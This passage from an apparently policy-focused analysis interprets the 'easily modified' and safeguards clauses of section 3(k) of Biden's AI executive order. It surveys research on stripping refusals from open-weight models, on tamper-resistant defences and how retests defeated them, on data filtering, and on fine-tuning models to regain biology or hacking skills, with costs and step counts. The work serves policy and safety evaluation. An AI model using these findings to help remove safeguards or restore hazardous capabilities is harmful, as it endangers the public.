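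The institute also warned that tests before release will miss some of what happens later, because many people will experiment with a released model and no testing team can reproduce all their work in a few weeks. The institute suggested that developers estimate how much performance might still improve, allow for more improvement in models that work differently from earlier ones, and leave a margin of safety. This estimate is in effect a forecast of how modifiable a model is, and developers who plan to publish the weights have to make it before release.

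The institute's 2025 glossary defined "model performance" as a model's capability and "adaptability to a new task or unseen data". Section 3(k) covers models that exhibit, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance at dangerous tasks. If performance includes adaptability, a model that can readily learn a dangerous task might already "exhibit" some performance at it, and the modification clause would hardly matter. The institute probably didn't intend this, because the entry looks like a general technical definition and nothing in the draft applies it to the clause.

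NIST (2025) released this second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, and left it open for comment until 15 March.

Booth and colleagues treat fine-tuning slightly differently in NIST's guidance on secure software, where they include it in "AI model development" along with designing, training and evaluating a model. This gives the narrow reading a little support, because it makes someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model a developer and not just a user who has altered it. But they wrote the guidance to get people to follow secure practices at every stage, so their wording is weak evidence about section 3(k). NIST's online glossary doesn't explain the clause.

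NTIA requested public comments on open-weight models in February 2024 and received 332. It could have used the request to ask what "could be easily modified" means. In the questions that Hugging Face reproduced in its response, NTIA asked how to define "open" and "widely available", including whether 10,000 or a million recipients should be enough, and how the risks change when the fine-tuning code is also public. But its questions on openness and risk didn't include how much work a modification could take and still be easy. The glossary of NTIA's final report doesn't explain the phrase, and the background chapter uses the word "customize", which also covers harmless adaptation.

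Hugging Face's response is more useful on how access affects modification. It argues that open weights are riskier than a hosted service only under certain conditions, including that the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning the service doesn't offer and that the service's safeguards withstand simple tricks. Otherwise, the attacker could get the same result from the closed model. On this view, a closed model isn't necessarily hard to modify, and much depends on what fine-tuning its developer offers.

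### Five cases

The table applies the narrow and broad readings to five models, counting a modification as easy if it would be easy for a skilled engineer outside the company. All five models meet the definition's other four conditions. The second model has no dangerous skill, while the other four have one but refuse to use it. Those four might already meet the definition because of the word "exhibits" and the sentence about safeguards, so the table covers only the modification clause.

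| Model | Who can change the weights | Narrow reading: only existing skills count | Broad reading: added skills count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model that refuses | Anyone with suitable machines | Covered, if the refusals are easy to remove | Covered, on the same condition |
| Open-weight model that never learned the skill | Anyone with suitable machines | Not covered | Covered, if the skill is easy to teach |
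| Closed model with a fine-tuning service | The developer, and customers within limits | Covered, if customers can train away the refusals | Covered, on the same condition or if customers can add a dangerous skill |
| Closed model without a fine-tuning service | Only the developer | Not covered, unless prompts and tools count as modification | Not covered, with the same exception |
| Closed model whose weights someone has stolen | The developer and anyone with a copy | Covered, if the refusals are easy to remove | Covered, on the same condition |

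For the open-weight model that refuses, the result depends on the model's tamper resistance, whichever reading is used. Both of the institute's drafts mention training methods that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and a developer who used one successfully could argue that the model isn't *easily* modified. The developer would also have to reconcile that argument with the safeguards sentence.

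The narrow and broad readings differ most for a model that never learned a dangerous skill because its developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data. Such a model falls outside the definition on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading it does so only if the skill would be hard to add. The broad reading therefore gives developers a reason to test whether their filtering survives fine-tuning, which helps in assessing the risk of misuse. It also makes the classification less certain, because developers have to guess what data other people can find.

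A fine-tuning service lets customers do some of the work of modifying a model while the developer keeps control of the weights. The institute warned that customers could use such a service to train a model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often, which are two of the four changes. But the developer can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and close the account, and how well it does so partly determines how easy the modification is. Because the service makes modification easier, the same weights could be in the class only while the company offers it.

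That is a strange way to classify a model. It is also unclear whether the closed model without a service falls outside the modification clause. Outsiders can change only its prompts and tools, but its developer could probably remove the refusals in a day, and the clause has no exception for developers. The order also required companies to report how they guarded their weights. If keeping the weights secret took a model out of the class, a company with excellent security would not have had to report on that security.

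It may be better, then, to ask how easily a competent engineer who had the weights could modify the model, regardless of who actually has them. Under that test, all four models with the dangerous skill are equally easy to modify if their refusals are equally easy to remove, and the form of release affects only how many people could do it. The test fits the wording of section 3(k), which describes a type of model, not a type of release. But it ignores effective protection. A developer with good security and no fine-tuning service has made modification very hard for almost everyone, and could reasonably object to having its model described as easy to modify.

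The risk of theft is the strongest reason to accept that drawback. Someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, though the thief may lack some of the developer's software. If a model joined the class only after a theft, the duty to report on security would come too late to help prevent it. The institute covered theft in a separate part of its guidelines and advised developers to match their security to the likely attackers. For many chemical and biological risks, it thought that checks on users might be enough to keep out unsophisticated attackers, and that the highest levels of security might be unnecessary unless a developer expected capable, well-funded thieves. Those thieves are also the most likely to have the computers and engineers needed to modify what they steal.

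## Whether built-in safeguards can take a model out of the definition

A model meets the definition in Biden's executive order even if users receive it "with technical safeguards that attempt to prevent" them from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. A developer therefore can't keep a model out of the class by pointing out that it refuses to help with anything dangerous.

The thinking is that a model trained to refuse a task can still do it, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use that ability. Paul Scharre gave much the same explanation in the annotations from CNAS. He wrote that companies often train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but that others can easily train the refusals away, and that modifying a model may cost only a few hundred dollars. His note comes directly after the definition's main sentence, so he was probably explaining the modification clause, but his reasoning supports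 the safeguards sentence equally well.

### Safeguards around a model and inside it

A hosted service's filters, monitoring and account bans don't protect a model that people run on their own machines. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but users can trivially disable it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

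Other safeguards are part of the weights, including trained refusals, unlearning, and gaps left by filtering the training data. Only these are included in an open-weight release. The Biden administration recognized this distinction in section 4.6 of the order, which listed "the removal of safeguards within the model" among the security risks of publishing weights.

People can remove trained refusals from open-weight models cheaply and with little expertise. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of altered versions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closed models have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them.

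A model that can do something dangerous and whose only safeguards are ordinary refusals therefore meets the definition on any reading. The dispute is over whether safeguards that are hard to remove take a model out of it.

### The argument for an exception

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a trade body with about 375 member companies, some of them AI developers. In March 2024 it told NTIA that a large language model should fall outside the definition if its safeguards made it "extremely difficult to modify" for the dangerous tasks. SIIA's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024) treats the safeguards sentence as a "savings clause", a lawyer's term for wording that preserves something the rest of a text might take away. The argument has four steps:

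1. A model is in the class only if it exhibits the dangerous performance or someone could easily modify it to do so.
2. A model with working safeguards doesn't exhibit that performance.
3. If the safeguards are extremely difficult to undo, nobody could easily modify the model either.
4. The safeguards sentence doesn't override this test. It only stops developers from claiming an exemption because they have added some safeguard or other.

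SIIA's conclusion depends on the assumption that a safeguarded model doesn't "exhibit" its skill, though SIIA doesn't state this. The association worried that officials would otherwise treat every large model as dual-use, which would put all of them under the reporting duty and possibly under export controls.

On the opposing reading, the safeguards sentence means officials should judge the model as if it had no safeguards. If the capability is in the weights, the model already "exhibits" it under the definition, so officials don't need to ask whether the model could be easily modified or how hard its safeguards are to remove.

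### Testing both readings against the text

SIIA is right that the safeguards sentence can't be read apart from the rest of the definition. The statement that "models meet this definition even if" they have safeguards must mean that safeguards don't exclude a model that would otherwise qualify. Taken literally, it would also cover a harmless chatbot with a filter.

The claim about "exhibits" is the weak point. The safeguards sentence refers to "relevant unsafe capabilities" that a model has while its safeguards are in place, even though in everyday English a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents doesn't exhibit any skill with them. An "attempt to prevent" misuse can also succeed. The drafters used words of degree almost everywhere else in section 3(k), but they did not limit this sentence to weak or easily removed safeguards.

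SIIA's reading also makes the sentence on safeguards almost redundant, because the modification clause already covers a dangerous model whose safeguards are easy to remove. It would exempt too much as well, including closed models with strong safeguards and no fine-tuning service, unless changes by the developer count as modification.

Another possible argument for SIIA is that a model "provided to end users with" safeguards is one with a filter attached, whereas a safeguard trained into the weights is part of the model. This is hard to accept because Section 4.6 describes dual-use foundation models with safeguards inside them, although the drafters were writing there about safeguards that people can remove. NTIA similarly wrote of actors removing "superficial safeguards" from open models and didn't discuss deeper ones.

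SIIA's best argument is probably about purpose. If the reason for ignoring safeguards is that people can easily train them away, as Scharre's note suggests, that reason doesn't apply to safeguards that are hard to remove. But SIIA weakens its case by describing the excluded models as "not designed" for "non-civilian objectives", or not easily modified for them. Section 3(k) doesn't depend on what a developer designed a model to do, and the contrast between civilian and military uses belongs to the older, export-control meaning of "dual-use".

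For any model that has the dangerous capability, the text better supports the reading that safeguards do not take it out of the definition. This can seem harsh to a developer who has built very good safeguards, but the main consequence under the order was a duty to report, and the government had some reason to want to know about a dangerous model even if its safeguards were strong.

The two readings agree about a model that lacks the dangerous skill. The safeguards sentence then has no unsafe capability to apply to, and the only remaining test is whether someone could easily add one. If that would be extremely difficult, the model is outside the definition on either reading. (This assumes that "modified" covers adding new skills. On the narrow reading of that word, lacking the skill would be enough to put a model outside the definition.) So the two readings disagree only about models that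 have a dangerous skill nobody can access without enormous effort. No such language model seems to have existed in March 2024.

### Early tamper-resistant safeguards

A few months later, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented a method called TAR that was meant to produce one. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, and used an unlearning method to suppress its knowledge of a dangerous field. Then they ran 750 rounds of simulated attacks, in which an attacker fine-tuned the model for 64 steps (a step is one update of the weights on a batch of examples). After each round, they adjusted the original weights so that the same attacks would work less well.

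In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

a × L_safety(attack(θ)) + b × L_ordinary(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the first term is averaged over many attacks. That term is low when the attacked model remains unsure about dangerous text. The second is low when the unattacked model still handles ordinary text normally. For biology, the team set a to 4 and b to 1, so resistance to attack had four times the weight.

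"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for hazardous details. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. On the biology questions, the original model scored 70.5 per cent and the TAR model 28.1. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps, the TAR model averaged 35.2 per cent, while models protected by four other methods averaged between 61 and 66.

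This was a large improvement, but the biology version's score on unrelated general-knowledge questions fell from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then retested TAR using its developers' released model files and code. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, varying only the randomness in the training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biology score back to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60 per cent, close to the unprotected model's score. Using standard training software and slightly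 different settings made the attacks even more reliable.

The first version of the TAR model still had the knowledge, which the original test had missed, and Qi and colleagues drew it out without any attack. When they put the questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or another AI model read its full answers, it scored above 45 per cent. An updated version no longer had this problem, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

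Averaging also made TAR look stronger than it was. Its developers originally reported 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. The two most effective attacks carried only a fourteenth of the weight in the average. An attacker will use whichever method works, so the worst result matters more than the average. Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but reduced this to hundreds in the revised version of their paper.

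Qi and colleagues found similar problems with another defence, RepNoise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples undid much of the protection. A model protected with TAR also regained most of its biology knowledge after training on text unrelated to weapons. Qi and colleagues concluded that neither method had removed the information, since training on unrelated data can't teach a model what it doesn't know.

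That finding means the safeguards sentence in section 3(k) would still apply, because TAR had hidden the skill, much as a refusal does, rather than removed it. Removing the skill, as TAR had appeared to do, could have taken a model out of the definition on either reading.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Broader tests of refusals have been discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They tuned each attack over 40 trials and scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. They excluded any altered model that had lost more than a tenth of its score on a general test, because an incompetent model isn't much use to an attacker even if it complies with every request.

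All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test, against 45 per cent for the unprotected one. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Defences did better against an attacker limited to 64 steps and a small share of harmful data. In the best case, one reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could help against accidental damage or a careless attacker, but the skilled engineer in the previous section wouldn't stay within those limits.

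Most of these models have eight billion parameters or fewer, which puts them below the definition's minimum size. The team also ran a smaller set of attacks on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes the lack of rigorous studies of how resistance changes with model size. A defence that works on a small model may be stronger or weaker on one large enough for section 3(k) to cover.

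Casper and colleagues distinguish between filtering whole scientific fields out of the training data, which seems to give more durable protection, and filtering out toxic language or examples of compliance, which doesn't. The best-known example of filtering a whole field is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose tests included 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The forum post estimates that this fine-tuning cost only about $200, because the models were small. Resistance to a $200 attack is weak evidence of resistance to a $20,000 one, which a small company could still afford.

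A model that contains no information about a harmful subject may still be easy to modify. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that showing this information is absent can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. Two models can give identical answers to every question and contain the same information, yet learn at very different speeds because their weights are arranged differently. The paper constructs an example that contains no harmful information, by either of two measures, but acquires the missing ability in a single step. This example is a mathematical construction and doesn't show that real filtered models behave this way. It does mean that a developer has to test how quickly a model can regain a harmful skill, as well as whether the skill is present.

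Özcan and colleagues think it is "far too early to dismiss" these methods, and the field is only a few years old. But Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome. Because the definition says "easily", a safeguard need not be unbreakable to take a model outside the modification clause, provided that the skill isn't already in the weights.

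### What a developer would have to show

On the better reading of section 3(k), a developer would first have to show that the model lacks the dangerous skill. A low score on one multiple-choice test isn't enough, as the TAR model showed. Testers would need to ask in several formats and make a serious effort to draw the skill out. They would then need to train the model on harmless material and test it again, because a skill that reappears after such training was present all along.

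The developer would also have to show that adding the skill isn't easy, and specify for whom. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. A comparable claim about a model would specify the attacker's resources, methods and time. Officials would still have to decide whether resisting that attacker was enough.

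The testers would need the weights, not just access to a hosted version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends audits with this access and treats worst-case tests after hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It also recommends that developers consider other changes, including pruning, merging and distillation, because attackers can use methods that a defence wasn't built to resist. Ideally the testers would be outsiders who know how the defence works and have time to design attacks against it. They should repeat each attack and report the most successful run. They should also check that the altered model is still competent, which can help the developer's case because some attacks ruin the model.

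Few developers have published tests of how dangerous their models are once safeguards are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that makers of open-weight models were testing for this comprehensively. OpenAI came closer with its gpt-oss models in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it fine-tuned them for malicious tasks before release and reported that the fine-tuned models stayed below its threshold for high capability.

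People have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals. That doesn't refute OpenAI's argument, which was about how capable the models could become without their safeguards. This is the right kind of argument for section 3(k), although OpenAI's internal threshold differs from the order's "serious risk". In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) say developers should release advanced weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, but at present each company decides for itself what evidence is credible.

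On SIIA's reading, the developer would only have to show that the model's safeguards resist tampering, not that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities. That would still require the same adversarial testing, and none of the refusal defences in *TamperBench* would have passed.

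## How hard it is to add a dangerous capability a model lacks

Removing a model's refusals only requires changing its behaviour, because the model already has the skill. *Public Safety*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without making the model less capable.

Adding a skill to a model requires suitable data and enough expertise to check the result. The attempt can still fail, since a model may learn the vocabulary of virology but give wrong answers. If "modified" is read broadly, trying to add a skill is the most direct way to test whether a model meets the modification clause.

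### OpenAI's attempt on gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most thorough published attempt to add dangerous capabilities to a large language model, using one of its own. Before the company released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as capable as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). That model has about 117 billion parameters, well above the definition's minimum.

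The team considered an attacker who had strong machine-learning skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. The team used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so most real attackers would have had worse tools.

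The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its general test scores stayed about the same. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. They compared the resulting model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

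The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the other open-weight models, though often only slightly. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data to address that weakness. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

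The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which players break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole operation step by step, every model scored zero without hints. Several other ways of improving the hacking model added at most four percentage points.

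The team attributed most of the gains in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browser. This matters for the modification clause because losing refusals adds no skill, and a browser is arguably part of the system around a model, not the model itself. In the hacking tests, by contrast, gpt-oss had never refused and the browser rarely helped, so any improvement had to come from new skill, and the model improved very little. Most failures were of general competence, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to avoid such mistakes, and further specialist training did not fix them.

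OpenAI judged the results against its internal "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. This is close to the weapons example in section 3(k), so the study is more relevant to the definition than most company tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to" the decision to release the model.

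The margin in biology may have been small. OpenAI rated o3, released in April 2025, below High, but treated ChatGPT Agent, released that July, as High in biology. A model roughly level with o3 was therefore only a few months of progress from High. The team also acknowledged that its comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, because it did not fine-tune those models and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

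Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, may be a later example. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights last. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI helped write, mentions safety evaluations in its account of the release, but not whether they included hostile fine-tuning.

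### Leaving the material out of training

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biological data. The halving seems to have made little difference, because o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, did about as well on biology questions. Wallace and colleagues did not try putting the removed documents back, which they listed as a limitation of their study.

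In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues ran a much cleaner experiment. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how much weapons-related biology the researchers filtered out of the training data. The strictest filter removed between eight and ten per cent of all documents, including a good deal of harmless science. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the hardest version of the WMDP biology questions, in which a model can't compare the possible answers.

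The team then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, across 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had brought back the knowledge in models treated with TAR, but it brought back none in the filtered models, so the information was probably missing from them and not just hidden.

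But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes close to ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs about $50, less than the Effective Altruism Forum post's estimate of $200. They also say that recovering the lost performance takes at most 10,000 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted that many. Either way, computing power is not much of an obstacle, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

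They expect data to be the bottleneck. Their attack used an existing collection of 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, which had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That collection is a fairly harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, which could be harder to assemble because it would need people with rare expertise. Nobody yet knows how much effort such a dataset would take or how well training on it would work.

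Modifying the same filtered model might cost $50 if a suitable dataset is already public, and many thousands of dollars plus an expert's time if it isn't. Whether the model "could be easily modified" then depends less on the model than on what other people have published.

Filtering can also be bypassed without changing the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer along with each question, the models did well. An attacker could get a similar effect by connecting a model to a search tool. The team could stop the models from using the passages by adding circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

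The team also points out that a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. This is a fair point about single facts, but less so about tasks that require combining dozens of papers, where a capable model could save a novice a lot of work. Under section 3(k), a filtered model that performs well when given ordinary documents arguably "exhibits" that performance already, so its developer couldn't rely on filtering alone to avoid the definition.

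These results come from tests of factual knowledge in one subject, run on fairly weak models that fall below the definition's minimum size. It is unknown whether filtering protects a model with hundreds of billions of parameters equally well.

### Retraining biological models

Filtering the training data has been the main safeguard for models trained on DNA or proteins, but attackers can get the missing data much more easily for these models because scientists publish most of the relevant sequences. NTIA quotes a warning about this from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Less than a month after the release of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses aren't known to cause disease, and doctors use them to deliver gene therapy, so this change wasn't dangerous in itself. But the centre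 concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability "is far from final".

The developers of Evo 2 left all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this exclusion held up in the seven-billion-parameter version, and the results varied by skill.

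The model improved fastest at predicting the genomes of viruses closely related to those in the new training data. After about 43 minutes of training on one processor, it could predict the genome of a virus species it had never seen roughly as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind in its original training data. More distant relatives were much harder to predict. In one family of viruses, twenty times as many training steps reduced the model's uncertainty by only about a fifth, and in another, forty times as many made no significant difference.

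Wei and colleagues also had the model rank mutations by their effect on a virus. At first, its rankings barely correlated with laboratory results (0.034, where 1 is perfect agreement). After about 29 hours of processor time, the correlation rose to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter.

But the team got almost the same result, 0.159, without fine-tuning Evo 2, by applying a simple statistical method to its internal activity. Evo 2 had apparently learned much of this skill from the organisms its developers did include in the training data. Similarly, further training added only about five per cent to the best correlation for predicting how deadly a flu strain is to mice. In these cases, the filter had not fully removed the skill, so it did not need to be restored.

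All of these correlations are modest, and Wei and colleagues say that the model isn't readily exploitable for harm. They also had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much skill the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training pairs of protein models from scratch, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without. The models followed the ESM-2 design and came in five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned each filtered model on viral proteins until it matched its unfiltered counterpart.

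The table gives the cost of doing so for the three largest sizes, at the team's rate of $4 per processor-hour.

| Parameters | Cost to restore prediction of viral protein sequences | Cost to restore prediction of viral mutations' effects |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | about $1 | no clear loss to restore |
| 650 million | $13 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Restoring the largest model took less than half a per cent of the computing used to train it, estimated by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is easy both by NTIA's comparison with building a model from scratch and in absolute terms.

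The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But a hundredfold increase would only bring it to about $8,000. Filtering also reduced viral skills more in the larger models, as its supporters would hope, while skills with other proteins hardly changed.

These figures leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, which would matter more if protein data weren't mostly public. When the team withheld only some groups of viruses, the model did worse mainly on those groups, so a model seems to need data on a particular kind of virus to become good at it. Further training on permitted, non-viral data recovered only part of the lost skill. Because filtering alone isn't enough, the team suggests controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves.

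None of these biological models would be a dual-use foundation model, because all the versions tested are below the size floor. They are probably too narrow as well. The tests also measure skill with viral sequences, not the ability to cause harm, and there is no accepted way to convert one into the other. The finding that carries over to language models is that the resources needed to restore a missing skill depend on the data. They have been small when suitable data was available.

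### What a failed attempt proves

If one team succeeds cheaply, that is enough to show that a model could be easily modified, but a failed attempt shows only that a particular team did not manage it with its own methods, data and budget. The result of a failed attempt is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do after modification, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why OpenAI might have fallen short of the true maximum. Their datasets were small and lacked, for instance, any examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, and other researchers have got better results with systems that divide a task among several copies of a model. Repeated attempts could also help an attacker. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve three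 quarters of them at least once. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but risky against a live system whose owner might notice.

Some attackers may also have data that the testers lack. NTIA thought that fine-tuning for cyberattacks would be most useful to groups that regularly run such operations, because they have plenty of examples to train on and places to experiment. So a state hacking unit could conceivably do better than OpenAI, even with worse engineers.

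Still, some failures are stronger evidence than others. If OpenAI couldn't make gpt-oss highly dangerous with its own training software and a budget of a million dollars or more, an outside engineer with a few thousand dollars would probably have failed too, at least in August 2025. The modification clause applies only if the change is easy, so a serious attempt that fails is good evidence that the clause didn't cover the model at the time. A success on that budget would have been harder to interpret, because it would have shown that the change was possible without showing that it was easy.

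A test designed for section 3(k) would therefore try several budgets and report where the attempts began to work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers a usable scale, with four levels of attacker:

- ordinary users with ready-made tools;
- skilled developers with a single machine;
- professional teams;
- groups with resources comparable to the original developer's.

The framework recommends judging an open-weight model by what a group with the developer's resources could get it to do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives similar advice, but both standards are too broad for deciding whether a model could be "easily" modified. The ordinary meaning of "easily" is closer to what skilled developers could do with a single machine, and perhaps what small professional teams could do.

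### When a model gains the capability after release

Section 3(k) sets no date for judging a model, so even a good test can become outdated as other people publish new data, software and models. Casper and colleagues describe "capability overhangs", skills well beyond what a developer advertised, which people have brought out with a little fine-tuning or by having a model reason in repeated steps. They say these overhangs are poorly understood for open-weight models.

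DeepSeek's distilled models are a harmless precedent for using a newer model to add capability to older ones. In January 2025, the company used R1 to make year-old models from Meta and Alibaba much better at mathematics. Nobody could have done this in the same way when the older models came out, because R1 didn't exist yet.

Suppose a company publishes a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024, having filtered virology out of its training data. A well-funded team spends six months trying to train it in virology and fails, mainly for lack of good data, so the model falls outside the "could be easily modified" clause. In 2026 a university publishes a large, carefully checked dataset for vaccine research, and by then a newer open-weight model can explain the difficult parts. In 2027 an engineer uses both to train the old model in virology in a weekend for $500. If that makes it highly capable at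 a task that poses a serious risk, the old model has become a dual-use foundation model three years after release, although its developer has not changed it.

It is hard to say exactly when the model entered the class. Section 3(k) says "could be", so it was probably the day someone could first have made the change easily, rather than the day the engineer succeeded. Nobody would have known at the time. Özcan and colleagues warn more generally that, without systematic testing, people may learn that an open-weight model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

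Something like this may already be happening with gpt-oss. OpenAI's main point of comparison was o3, which open-weight models have since well surpassed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The gap may now be smaller. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks in that evaluation, so an engineer could ask it for help that no open-weight model could give as well in 2025. The 2025 result therefore can't rule out that gpt-oss is now easy to make dangerous, though this evidence doesn't show that it is.

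An attacker might use GLM-5.2 directly instead of modifying the older gpt-oss. That affects how much risk gpt-oss adds, but section 3(k) has no exception for models that nobody would modify.

If a model comes to meet the definition only after its weights are released, the developer can't recall them. Biden's reporting duty would not have fitted this case well either, because the company might have stopped developing such models years earlier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that if a released model later moves into the highest risk category, the response has to come from the wider "ecosystem". Hosting sites could remove copies, for example, or others could build better defences against the harm. Models also mostly move towards higher risk, because useful data and methods tend to spread once someone has published them.

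A drafter could specify that a model be judged by what was known at its release. This would give developers certainty, but a model would stay outside the class even if a way to make it dangerous later became widely known. Judging models continuously would be more accurate, but developers would have to keep retesting old releases with every new dataset and technique. McCaul's "foreseeably" is a possible compromise that would make developers responsible only for improvements they could reasonably expect at the time of release.

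However, not every old model will end up counting as a dual-use foundation model. gpt-oss fell short at hacking mostly because it lacked general competence. BLOOM is far less competent, and specialist data wouldn't make up for that, so an easy modification will probably never be enough to make it qualify.

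## Training compute as a stand-in, and how rules count later training

OpenAI needed its own training software, outside testers and a large computing budget to estimate what other people could turn gpt-oss into. The Commerce Department could not reasonably require that much work just to find out which companies had to report to it. Biden's drafters identified those companies by the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which is much easier to measure.

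### The reporting duty in section 4.2

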